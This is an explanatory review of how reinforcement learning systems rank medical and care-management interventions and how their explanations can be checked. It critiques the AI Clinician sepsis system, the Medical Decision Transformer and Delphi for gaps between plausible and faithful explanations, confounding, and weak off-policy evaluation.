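# Explaining ranked recommendations from reinforcement learning systems in high-stakes care decisions

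## How a reinforcement learning system ranks care interventions, and what an explanation of the ranking must show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. It suits problems in which each decision affects later options, which are common in medicine. Researchers have applied it to fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis, mechanical ventilation, insulin, and the work of care managers who decide whether a patient should get help with housing, food or a chronic illness. Such a system can produce a ranked recommendation, which lists the interventions available for one patient in order of the long-run outcome the system predicts for each.

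A reinforcement learning system ranks care interventions by numerical scores, which usually come from a neural network and don't include reasons. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to supply those reasons. To judge whether a supplied reason is the real one, a reader needs to know something about what the scores measure and whose decisions they came from.

### One patient, four interventions

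The patient in this example is an invented 52-year-old woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. She has diabetes and unstable housing, and has gone to the emergency department twice in six months. Her care manager can offer chronic condition support, food assistance, housing assistance or watchful waiting (no new help for now).

Her *state* is the list of features the system holds about her today. An *action* is one of the four interventions. The *reward* is a number the designers assign to what happens next, such as −1 for a month with an emergency visit or hospital admission and 0 for a month without one. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Staff also follow a policy, though nobody has written it down. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) presents the standard formal model, the Markov decision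 process, which also includes the probability of each possible next state.

The Markov assumption is that the current state and action contain everything that helps to predict the next state. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, point out that designers can meet this assumption by including the patient's history in the state. However, they can include only the history that somebody recorded.

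The *action value*, or Q-value, is the total future reward to expect if staff take action *a* in state *s* now and follow a policy π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, here 0.9, shrinks later rewards, so an admission two months from now counts as −0.81. Suppose the system's current values for this patient are −0.40 for chronic condition support, −0.55 for food assistance, −0.62 for housing assistance and −0.90 for watchful waiting. Sorting these values from highest to lowest gives the ranked list. All four are negative because the only reward is a penalty, and −0.40 amounts to a prediction of 0.4 bad months, with later months discounted.

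Each intervention's value depends on the policy the system assumes for every later decision. Two systems with the same data and the same reward can therefore rank the interventions differently if they assume different later policies.

### Two rules for learning the values

SARSA takes its name from the five items in each update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After each recorded step it moves the old value a little towards a new target:

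Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that staff actually took there. Q-learning differs in one term. It replaces the value of the action taken next with the value of the best action available next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Say that staff gave the patient chronic condition support, that she went to the emergency department that month, and that staff then arranged food assistance. In her new state the value of food assistance is −0.30, while the best option, housing assistance, has a value of −0.10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two updates are:

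SARSA: −0.40 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × (−0.30) + 0.40) = −0.487

Q-learning: −0.40 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × (−0.10) + 0.40) = −0.469

Although the gap is only 0.018, the lists will rank the interventions differently if the same sequence happens to a second patient in the same state while the other values stay fixed.

| Intervention | Starting value | After two SARSA updates | After two Q-learning updates |
|---|---|---|---|
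| Chronic condition support | −0.40 | −0.565 | −0.531 |
| Food assistance | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| Housing assistance | −0.62 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| Watchful waiting | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

SARSA now ranks food assistance first, while Q-learning still ranks chronic condition support first. Both use the same records and reward, and the patient's diabetes does not cause the difference, so an explanation that listed only her medical features would not show why the rankings differ.

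### Learning from what staff already did

Medical systems mostly use offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from past records, because it would be unethical to try a bad treatment on a patient to see what happens. The pattern of human choices in those records is called the behaviour policy.

When run on such records, SARSA estimates the action values of the behaviour policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Q-Function Regularization* (2023) describes the task as finding the Q-function that minimises the average squared gap between Q(s, a) and r + γQ(s′, a′) over the recorded steps only. The resulting value for housing assistance estimates the total discounted reward if staff arrange housing assistance now and then carry on as they usually do.

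Ranking by these values and taking the top item is therefore one step of improvement on staff practice. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes the same procedure and adds that a single step cannot in general guarantee the best possible behaviour. The step can be repeated by estimating the values of the improved policy and then improving on that policy. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) tested whether repetition helps, using benchmark data from simulated robots, and found that often it did not. On one dataset from a moderately skilled hopping robot, a one-step method scored 83.3, against 58.8 for the best earlier repeated method. Each round of repetition favours actions whose values are overestimated, and the next round builds on the error. Repetition did better on data from a running robot that moved at random, scoring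 35.4 against 6.9 for one step, because random movement covers far more of the possible actions.

They advise repeating the step when the data are plentiful and varied, and stopping after one when the behaviour policy is already fairly good but narrow. Care records look more like the narrow case, though applying this advice to them means extrapolating from robots.

SARSA only partly keeps recommendations in line with actual practice. Basu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, chose it for a care-management system partly for safety, reasoning that it would keep them in line. SARSA does tie its values to staff practice, and *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) confirms that one-step methods never evaluate a policy with actions from outside the data. But the ranking needs a value for every intervention on the list, including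 those staff almost never gave to similar patients, and the network has to extrapolate those values. Riachi and colleagues cite work showing that such extrapolated values tend to be too high. Brandfonbrener and colleagues address this by also keeping the improvement step close to the behaviour policy. Without that constraint, the top-ranked interventions can still depart from staff practice. Basu did block interventions that broke clinical rules, but that is a different restriction.

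Housing assistance may rank low because staff seldom followed it up, and a patient left on a waiting list goes back to hospital. Explaining the low rank as "housing matters less than diabetes for this patient" would then misinterpret a correctly computed number.

### Four questions about one list

Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by what each method explains and how. The review includes 176 works that explain the whole policy, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a sequence of steps. A ranked list raises four questions that do not match these categories, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

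The question "Why is chronic condition support listed first?" concerns one patient and one action. Feature attribution answers it by scoring how much each patient feature contributed to the output. Other methods describe the outcome the action should lead to. The survey lists 54 works of the first kind and 31 of the second, but 32 of the 54 use saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered in an image and so don't help with a record made of diagnoses and laboratory values.

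An explanation of why the top intervention ranks above food assistance has to account for the difference between their values. If two recent emergency visits lower all four values by the same amount, they help explain why the top value is as low as −0.40, but not why it is 0.15 higher than the second. One way to explain the difference is reward decomposition, which splits each value into parts for different kinds of reward. The difference also needs an error range. In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) advise that a system withhold its recommendation when the plausible range for a treatment's effect runs from harm to benefit. By the same logic, if the range for the 0.15 difference includes zero, the accurate explanation is that the system has no grounds for ranking one intervention above the other.

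A counterfactual explanation shows what would reverse the order by giving a slightly altered patient for whom food assistance would come first. Saulières found only five works that produce such altered states. The altered patient must be possible, which is hard to ensure. One method in the survey, applied to the game Ms Pac-Man, explained a move to the right by generating a screen with no Ms Pac-Man on it. The clinical equivalent would be a woman with an insulin prescription, very high blood sugar and no diabetes. Even a realistic altered patient only describes the system's behaviour. If recording the patient's housing as stable reverses the order, that does not show that stable housing would keep her out of hospital.

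An explanation must also show what the policy does across all patients. If the system almost never recommended food assistance, someone reading cases one at a time would not notice, even if the explanation for each patient were sound. Policy-level methods address this either by learning a readable policy from the start or by training a surrogate model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the opaque one. The surrogate imitates imperfectly, and when it disagrees with the original policy about a patient, its reasons explain a recommendation that the system never made.

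Little is known about whether these methods help users. Of the 238 papers that Saulières classes as clearly within the field, 55 included a user study.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The language-processing paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The paper gives the example of a program that learns from explanations people wrote and then writes explanations for another model's decisions. These will sound right even though nothing ties them to the decisions they explain.

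Such a program, attached to the care-management list, might report that chronic condition support comes first because the patient's diabetes puts her at high risk of admission. Her care manager would find that sensible. But the network's ranking could actually depend on three missed phone calls, which in the training data happened to go with poor results from food and housing assistance. The explanation would then be plausible but unfaithful. Changing the network's inputs can show this, since removing the diabetes would leave the order the same, while setting the missed calls to zero would move food assistance to the top.

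The faithful explanation would be that chronic condition support is first because of three missed calls. The care manager would probably think this silly, and that reaction is useful because it points to a defect in the system. The plausible explanation would have hidden the defect by offering a good reason for the ranking.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) reports that researchers have no agreed metric for faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the question as open, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and give results that vary by task and model. Both works concern large language models. A network that takes in a few dozen patient features and outputs a handful of values is much easier to probe, since anyone with access can rerun it on an altered patient record in a fraction of a second. These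 tests can still mislead, because deleting a diabetes diagnosis, for example, proves little if an insulin prescription stays in the record and carries the same information.

### A faithful explanation of a wrong value

A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the system ranks interventions, but the system can still be wrong about patients. The main reason to doubt it is confounding, which occurs when the reasons for giving an intervention also affect the outcome. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) uses the example of kidney stones, where the size of the stone influences both the doctor's choice of treatment and the patient's recovery.

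The same thing can happen to the care manager's list. Suppose staff gave housing assistance to 100 people, 80 of whom were sleeping rough, and food assistance to another 100, 20 of whom were sleeping rough. Among rough sleepers, 50% of those given housing assistance later went to hospital, compared with 60% of those given food assistance. Among everyone else, the figures were 10% and 20%. Housing assistance did better in both groups, but 42 of its recipients went to hospital overall, compared with 28 of those given food assistance, because more of its recipients were sleeping rough. If the record has no field for sleeping rough, the system compares only the totals and ranks food first. The explanation "Food assistance is first because fewer recipients go to hospital" would accurately describe why the system chose that ranking, but it would be bad advice about the patient.

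Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis treatment system that Raghu and colleagues trained with a reward that penalised high SOFA scores, a measure of organ failure. The learned policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severely ill patients. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of severe cases. Gottesman and colleagues suggested that aggressive treatment earned poor rewards because the severe cases in the records had received it and still had high scores, with no untreated severe cases to show how much worse the alternative might be. A perfectly faithful explanation of the policy would have given worse organ failure as the reason for less aggressive treatment.

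Gutman and colleagues set out the conditions for estimating a treatment's effect from patient records. One is that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. Another is that no unmeasured factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. No test on the data can confirm this last condition, and if it fails, adding more patients will not remove the error. Analysts can, however, assume a certain amount of hidden confounding and check whether the recommendation stays the same.

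### What each kind of check can establish

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the evidence for a medical policy in six rungs. The lowest, formulation, concerns whether the states, actions and rewards make clinical sense. Next come identification (whether the records can support the comparison), estimation of the policy's value, stress testing under plausible changes, a prospective study in the real workflow, and monitoring after launch. Each higher rung depends on the lower ones and does not replace them. Zhao mainly criticizes researchers for presenting a good score on historical data as evidence of better care.

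The ladder is about policies. Zhao warns only briefly about explanations, saying that an explanation's plausibility after the fact is no evidence that it is causally faithful. Developers of these systems rely on four kinds of check, presented here from the weakest evidence about a policy to the strongest. What each check implies for an explanation has to be worked out separately.

The simplest way to evaluate the ranking is to count how often the system's first choice matches the logged decision, meaning whatever the clinician or care worker did, right or wrong. Suppose staff choose correctly for 70% of patients. A system that copies them exactly scores 100% agreement and is right 70% of the time. A system that corrects half of their mistakes scores 85% and is right 85% of the time. A system that is always right scores 70%. Agreement therefore ranks the three systems in reverse order of accuracy.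 The measure is also partly circular because the system was trained on the staff's choices, so it can learn any habit they share, good or bad, and score higher for it.

A policy's agreement with clinicians is weak evidence for an explanation of its recommendations. Riachi and colleagues discuss work by Yu and colleagues, who built two policies for taking patients off ventilators and dosing sedatives. One used reward weights inferred from clinicians' behaviour, and the other gave all the weights the same value. The first matched clinicians on 99.6% of ventilation decisions and 54.2% of sedative doses, and the second on 99.7% and 53.5%, although the two sets of weights were very different. An explanation that cited the weights ("the system is mainly avoiding a failed removal of the tube") could therefore be true of one policy and false of the other, and a reader could not tell which from the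 match rates. The near-perfect match on ventilation was also easy to achieve, because changes of ventilation are rare in the records.

Audited decisions are a better standard. Someone else has compared the logged choice with the chart, a guideline or the outcome, so the review can show that staff were wrong and the system's alternative was reasonable. It can also show whether the reason given in an explanation appears in the patient's chart, which a match rate cannot do. Hindsight may have influenced reviewers who knew the outcome, and the system's explanation may have influenced those who read it first. Basu drew 200 cases for review, all of them cases where the system and staff had differed, so the sample cannot reveal errors they shared. A reviewer who finds an explanation convincing has shown only that it is plausible.

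Off-policy evaluation uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody followed. The basic method, importance sampling, gives each patient's history a weight. For each decision, it divides the probability that the new policy would make the recorded choice by the probability that staff would make it, then multiplies these ratios together. The weights can become extreme. If the new policy makes the recorded choice with probability 0.8 and staff with probability 0.2, each decision contributes a factor of 4, and after five decisions the patient's weight is 1,024. With the probabilities reversed, the weight falls below one thousandth. An estimate from thousands of patients may therefore depend mostly on a few of them. Other methods predict outcomes with a model instead, and doubly robust methods combine the two approaches.

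The estimates can be implausible. Riachi and colleagues examine a study by Cheng and colleagues on ordering blood tests, in which the method often gave random policies higher estimated values than the clinicians' own policy. One random policy ordered tests 1% of the time, yet its estimated information gain was larger than that of clinicians, who ordered more. The likely cause was a poor model of when clinicians order tests.

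Hidden confounding affects off-policy evaluation as well as learning. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that most of the literature assumes there is none, although it is generally present in health care. Basu estimated a reduction in acute events of 12.0 percentage points by one method and 11.2 by a doubly robust one, and took their closeness as a sign that unmeasured confounding was unlikely to matter much. That conclusion does not follow, because both methods used the same recorded features, and a factor missing from the records could bias both estimates in the same direction. Zhao therefore treats agreement between estimators as a diagnostic and also asks for others, including the effective sample size and the share of decisions that lie outside reliable data.

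Off-policy evaluation does not test the explanations. It uses the recommended actions but not the reasons given for them, so replacing every explanation with an invented one would leave the estimate unchanged. A careful chart review is probably more useful for checking explanations, even though it is weaker evidence about the policy.

A randomised trial gives the best evidence that a policy improves outcomes, because assigning patients or care teams to the system by chance balances both recorded and unrecorded differences between groups. Clinicians accept some recommendations and ignore others, so the trial tests what Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy, and any explanation on the screen is part of that policy. To measure what the explanation contributes, researchers must give some participants the same recommendations without it. Even this comparison measures the explanation's influence,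 not its accuracy. If the recommendations are good, a false explanation that persuades clinicians to follow them will improve the measured outcomes. Only tests on the system itself, which alter its inputs and recompute the values, give direct evidence of whether the stated reasons produced the ranking.

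## Sepsis: reading the policy of the AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Alongside antibiotics, intensive care doctors give intravenous fluids, which increase blood volume, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. Both raise blood pressure, and too much of either can cause harm. Doctors adjust them repeatedly over several days, without firm evidence on when to start or how much to give.

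*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2018) presented the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system for these two treatments. It became the most prominent system of its kind, according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which used it in a study with clinicians. Developers still compare new sepsis systems with it, and the faults its critics described can arise in any policy learned from treatment records.

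### How the records became a policy

The developers took 17,083 intensive care admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital. They used 80% of these to build the AI Clinician's policy and the rest to choose between versions of it. They ran the final test on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, taken from eRI, a research database belonging to Philips.

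The AI Clinician's developers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results. They then used k-means clustering to sort the steps into 750 groups of similar records, and each group became one patient state. The policy therefore could not distinguish between two patients in the same state.

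Each action combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 combinations. For both treatments, the lowest level was no dose, and each of the other four covered a quarter of the nonzero doses in the records.

| Treatment | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids (mL in four hours) | 0 | 1–50 | 50–180 | 180–530 | over 530 |
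| Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) | 0 | 0.001–0.08 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.22–0.45 | over 0.45 |

The only reward came at the end of the patient's history. It was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. The discount factor was 0.99, so a late death counted almost as much as an early one.

To learn the policy, the developers counted how often each action in each state led to each possible next state, leaving out any transition that occurred fewer than five times. They then applied policy iteration, which starts from a random policy and improves it until it stops changing. For comparison, they estimated the value of the clinicians' policy with SARSA's update rule. They repeated all this for 500 different clusterings and kept the version with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value.

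### The case for the AI Clinician

On the Philips data, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The AI policy recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the AI policy.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough formula relating these values to death rates. If *m* is the death rate and *T* the average number of steps, the value is about 100 × γᵀ × (1 − 2*m*). If the Philips patients had histories of about 14.4 steps, the average in MIMIC-III, the clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who actually died in hospital, and the AI policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. Better doses of two supportive treatments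 are unlikely to save nearly everyone, so the estimate for the AI policy was probably far too optimistic.

In a second, more direct comparison, the developers averaged the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended for each patient, and plotted mortality against it. For both fluids and vasopressors, mortality was lowest when the gap was close to zero and rose as the gap widened in either direction. Clinicians had given close to the recommended dose 58% of the time for vasopressors and 36% for fluids.

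The developers based their argument for interpretability on random forests, models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. Using the patient variables, one set of forests predicted whether clinicians had given a drug, and another predicted whether the AI policy would have given it. The developers then ranked the variables by their importance to each prediction. They concluded that the system's decisions were "clinically interpretable" and relied mainly on sensible clinical and biological measurements.

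### How a useless policy can get a good plot

The plot of mortality against dose gap has a basic flaw because sicker patients receive larger doses and also die more often. Suppose, for example, that a vasopressor has no effect on survival and doctors give it to 1,000 patients according to how ill they are. One policy never recommends the drug, and another recommends a dose of 0.9 for the severely ill and none for anyone else.

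| Patients | Died | Dose given | Gap from "never treat" | Gap from "0.9 for the severely ill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 mildly ill | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 moderately ill | 20% | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 100 severely ill | 50% | 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.3 |

Under the first policy, mortality is lowest where doctors did what the policy recommends, and it rises as they depart from it. Under the second policy, mortality follows a complete U, from 50% at a gap of −0.3 to 5% at zero and 20% at +0.2. Both plots seem to support their policy, although the drug does nothing. If the drug did work, and 80% of the severely ill would have died without it, the plot for "never treat" would stay the same, because the records contain no severely ill patients who went untreated.

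Gottesman and colleagues found this effect in real data. They trained a sepsis policy on data from 19,275 MIMIC-III patients, then drew the plot for that policy, a policy of random doses, and a policy of no treatment. All the plots were U-shaped, and for vasopressors the three policies' plots were indistinguishable.

The dose levels added to the distortion. Most recorded doses are small and a few are very large, so on a scale that fits the largest doses, the midpoint of every level except the top one is close to zero. Unless the policy recommends the top level, the gap between the recommended and received doses mostly reflects the dose the patient received. The AI Clinician's dose levels had the same design, and its developers later noted that most of its vasopressor recommendations were below 0.22, on a plot that ran from −1 to 1. The published curve could therefore have been distorted in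 the same way.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) pointed out another weakness themselves in their reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The plot averages the gaps for each patient, so someone who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. They drew a new plot using the sum of the absolute differences, and it looked different from the original. This corrects the averaging but does not remove the link between severity and dose.

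### Clusters, rare actions and a late reward

Two groups closely inspected policies of this kind, but neither examined the published one. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained their own on similar data. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to rebuild the system from its description because they could not get the code. They used one-hour steps and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. These findings show what the method can produce, but not what the AI Clinician itself would have recommended for a given patient.

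The clustering was unstable. K-means begins from random starting points, and different starts can sort the same patients differently. Gottesman and colleagues learned a policy from 100 clusters, then repeated the process four times, changing only the starting points. The later policies chose the same treatment as the first in just 26% of cases. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. If a clinician is told that a patient "is in a high-risk state", that state and the treatment that goes with it may depend largely on chance, even though the explanation sounds medical. Choosing the best-scoring of 500 clusterings, as the AI Clinician's developers did, doesn't remove this problem, because the runner-up could still lead to a different recommendation for the same patient.

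Sparse data caused another problem. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend little treatment for the sickest patients, as did the policy by Raghu and colleagues. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a related suggestion by Jeter and colleagues that common treatments have reliably poor results in severely ill patients, while rare ones can have high estimated values that are mostly noise.

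Suppose half the patients in some state die whichever treatment they receive. The usual treatment has hundreds of cases, so its estimated death rate stays near 50%. A treatment with five cases has a 19% chance of showing one death or none. If there are ten such treatments, the chance that at least one looks that good is 87%. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest estimated value will then usually recommend a rare treatment that is no better than the common one.

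Komorowski and colleagues replied that they had guarded against this by restricting the system to actions that clinicians took fairly often. They reported that clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, almost a third, clinicians chose it 5% of the time or less. The 5% threshold is itself low, since choosing at random among the 25 possible actions would select each one 4% of the time. The restriction excluded actions that clinicians almost never took, but many of the recommendations were still unusual.

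Jeter and colleagues also objected to the reward. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour stretch while their rebuilt policy recommended no treatment. They argued that a system rewarded only for survival at the end can't learn that vasopressors restore blood pressure. The developers answered that this was a single hand-picked case from a different model, and that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a very low pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the dose. They also defended the reward, citing trials in which treatment improved a short-term measurement but survival did not improve or even got worse.

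The developers were right that one patient proves little and that blood pressure is a poor substitute for survival. But giving the reward only at the end still makes individual decisions hard to judge. A patient's history in these data can contain up to 20 decisions but only one outcome, and Gottesman and colleagues note that analysts can often assess only the series as a whole. A high value for a dose at the third step may reflect what usually happened afterwards more than the effect of the dose.

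The four-hour steps can mislead in a similar way. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses and who recovers after receiving a vasopressor, all within four hours. The summary of that step could show a normal average pressure alongside a vasopressor dose, and the system could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four-hour steps were coarse and called them a compromise with the available data.

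Gottesman and colleagues found one more artefact by changing the list of actions. A policy that could decide only whether to put a patient on a breathing tube recommended the tube noticeably more often than clinicians did. The excess disappeared when they trained a policy that could also choose fluids and vasopressors. The first policy had identified patients who needed more care, but it recommended the tube because the list included no other treatment. Feature attribution would have highlighted genuine signs of severe illness and missed this reason.

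### The score for never treating anyone

In the published results, a policy of giving no fluids and no vasopressors had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy in most of the 500 versions. Jeter and colleagues took this as evidence that either the model or the evaluation was flawed.

Komorowski and colleagues explained that, for a no-treatment policy, importance sampling keeps only untreated patients, who are the healthiest and mostly survive. They argued that the AI policy's score could not have the same bias, because the policy recommended more vasopressors than clinicians gave. Their argument shows that the AI policy differs from giving no treatment, but not that its score came from typical patients.

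Gottesman and colleagues checked this for their own policy. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended, so the estimate depended on those 25. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients. For their evaluation, the AI Clinician's developers softened their policy to take other actions 1% of the time, so that no patient's weight would be exactly zero. But if that 1% is split evenly among 24 other actions, and clinicians were equally likely to make either choice, one disagreement still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than an agreement would.

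The developers had also tested their table of transition probabilities by simulating 2.5 million patient histories. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. However, the simulations followed the clinicians' policy, so the close match supports the table for common treatments but does not test it for the treatments the AI Clinician recommended.

### What the random forests could explain

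Jeter and colleagues were also unconvinced by the claim of interpretability, but one of their objections was mistaken. They said the importance rankings for the clinicians and the AI policy should be practically identical and that any difference was random. As Komorowski and colleagues replied, the forests were predicting different decisions, so the rankings ought to differ.

In one of their stronger objections, they imagined a policy that copies clinicians except that it withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses. The forests would rank those illnesses as important but give no clinical reason for the decision. The developers answered that this was the information they wanted, and such a ranking could alert a careful reader. But the ranking doesn't show whether a variable makes treatment more or less likely. If a policy withheld vasopressors from everyone with low blood pressure,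 blood pressure would still rank first, and a doctor would agree that it should be considered. Sensible variables can therefore make the explanation plausible without showing that the policy uses them correctly.

The forests were also surrogate models. They predicted only whether a drug was recommended, not the dose, and they used the original variables, whereas the policy used only the cluster. Komorowski and colleagues agreed in 2019 that the method "does not provide interpretability at the level of an individual patient", although the original paper had described its treatment decisions as individualised and clinically interpretable. They added that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

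The AI Clinician's policy is a table, so a faithful explanation of its recommendation for one patient was possible. The explanation would have named the patient's cluster, listed the estimated value of each available dose, and given the number of past cases behind each estimate. A doctor reading "this dose ranks first on the basis of six patients" would have seen the problem of rare actions immediately.

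### The Medical Decision Transformer

Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues tried a different design, MeDT, in *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024). MeDT uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to process the patient's whole history instead of a single cluster. During training, it learns to predict the dose clinicians gave, using the patient's history, eventual outcome and severity of illness at the next step. To get a recommendation, a clinician specifies survival as the outcome and sets a target for the next severity score. The score has seven parts, six for organ systems such as the liver or the heart and circulation, and one for everything else.

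MeDT outputs a probability for each dose, so its ranking differs from one based on action values. A dose ranks high if clinicians tended to give it in histories that reached the requested targets, and it may come first mainly because it is common. Abdul Rahman and colleagues found that MeDT mostly followed clinicians, and they suspected this was because more than 91% of the patients in the data had survived.

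The explanation is a heat map of the inputs. A transformer calculates attention weights, which control how much each item in a sequence draws on the others. MeDT's method multiplies each weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the output. It sets negative results to zero, averages the rest and accumulates them through the layers of the network. Because the method removes negative results, the map can't show what counted against a dose. It also doesn't compare the first-ranked dose with the second.

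Abdul Rahman and colleagues presented the map for one sample patient. For the fifth dose, the most relevant inputs were the second and third time steps and, among the severity targets, the one for the liver. The user requests that target, so part of the explanation concerns the request and not the patient's condition. The researchers suggest that clinicians could use such maps to notice when the model relies on irrelevant features.

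They tested only the doses, using off-policy evaluation and a second network that simulated patients. After ten simulated steps, the average severity score was 40.31 with MeDT and 40.50 with a network that imitated clinicians. They did not report altering the highlighted inputs to see whether the dose changed, or showing the maps to clinicians. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) also describes its recommendations as interpretable. It reports high treatment accuracy on two intensive care databases, but treatment accuracy does not test the explanations.

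### Delphi

*Delphi* (Tao, Qin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a system that gives clinicians a written reason for each recommendation. The system replaces the AI Clinician's arbitrary clusters with categories that doctors use, such as "low" or "high" blood pressure, and arranges them by organ system. It also assigns each patient to one of six groups by which organ system is failing. Each group has its own graph of presumed causes, which an algorithm derived from the MIMIC-III records. One chain might run from low blood volume through low blood pressure to poor kidney function. The system adjusts the strength of these links for each patient.

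Delphi combines action values from a neural network with explicit rules. Some rules come from clinical guidelines, and others from a network that the researchers first trained on past treatment data. An example rule recommends a medium vasopressor dose if blood pressure is low and lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, is high. For a patient who fits the first condition to a degree of 0.9 and the second to a degree of 0.7, the match is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Multiplying by the system's confidence in the rule, 0.8, gives the recommendation a support of 0.504. The final choice depends on both this support and the action values.

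A large language model, DeepSeek-V3, then writes the explanation from the patient's measurements and causal graph, the action values, the rules that applied and the relevant guidelines. This is better material than a list of important features because it includes quantities used in the decision, but the language model could still leave out the deciding factor or stress a rule that made no difference. Removing all the rules lowered Delphi's estimated value from 1.47 to 0.91, so the rules matter overall. To test a particular explanation, the researchers would have to remove the rule it cites and see whether the recommendation changes. They report no such test. The rules learned from past treatment could also carry over the problems of confounding and sparse data that affected earlier systems, and the explanation would then present flawed rules as readable medical advice.

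Tao and colleagues also reran the AI Clinician for comparison. With 750 clusters, its estimated value was 0.94 by weighted importance sampling and −0.84 once they capped the largest weights. The favourable estimate evidently depended on a few heavily weighted patients.

Eight intensive care physicians rated Delphi's decisions and the original doctors' decisions for 50 real patients without being told which was which. The doctors' decisions thus also received an independent review, though it was based on the raters' opinions and not the patients' outcomes. The physicians said they would adopt 83.75% of Delphi's decisions and 78% of the doctors'. On a seven-point scale, Delphi scored 5.40 for understandability and 5.01 for safety, compared with 4.96 and 4.54 for the doctors.

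Tao and colleagues credit the understandability score partly to the written explanations, but they do not describe any equivalent text for the historical decisions. If there was none, the raters could probably tell the Delphi suggestions from the historical decisions, and they were comparing a treatment with reasons to one without. The physicians also spent 12.1 seconds on each Delphi suggestion and 4.18 seconds on each historical decision. The researchers interpret the extra time as deeper reflection, but the physicians also needed time to read the explanations.

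In a second blinded comparison, with 30 items, physicians rated Delphi and a reinforcement learning system that offered no explanations. Delphi scored 4.8 for understandability and 4.6 for trust, while the other system scored 4.5 and 4.3. The two systems could recommend different treatments, so these gaps can't be attributed to the explanations alone. Oddly, recommendations without reasons still scored 4.5 out of 7 for understandability. The physicians may have been rating how familiar the treatment looked.

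The researchers also asked physicians why they had rejected some of Delphi's recommendations. Physicians most often said that the recommendation left out key factors (30% of answers). They also said that it was too simple and conflicted with clinical judgement (25%), or that the explanation was not clear enough (20%).

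## Low blood pressure and rheumatoid arthritis: policies built to be readable

A language model wrote Delphi's reasons, and it could misreport how the system had reached its recommendation. Researchers can avoid that risk by making the policy small enough for a doctor to read in full. The explanation is then guaranteed to be faithful, because the doctor reads the rule that produces the recommendation. *From Black Box to Bedside* instead uses a deep network trained on sepsis records, with shallow decision trees fitted to it afterwards.

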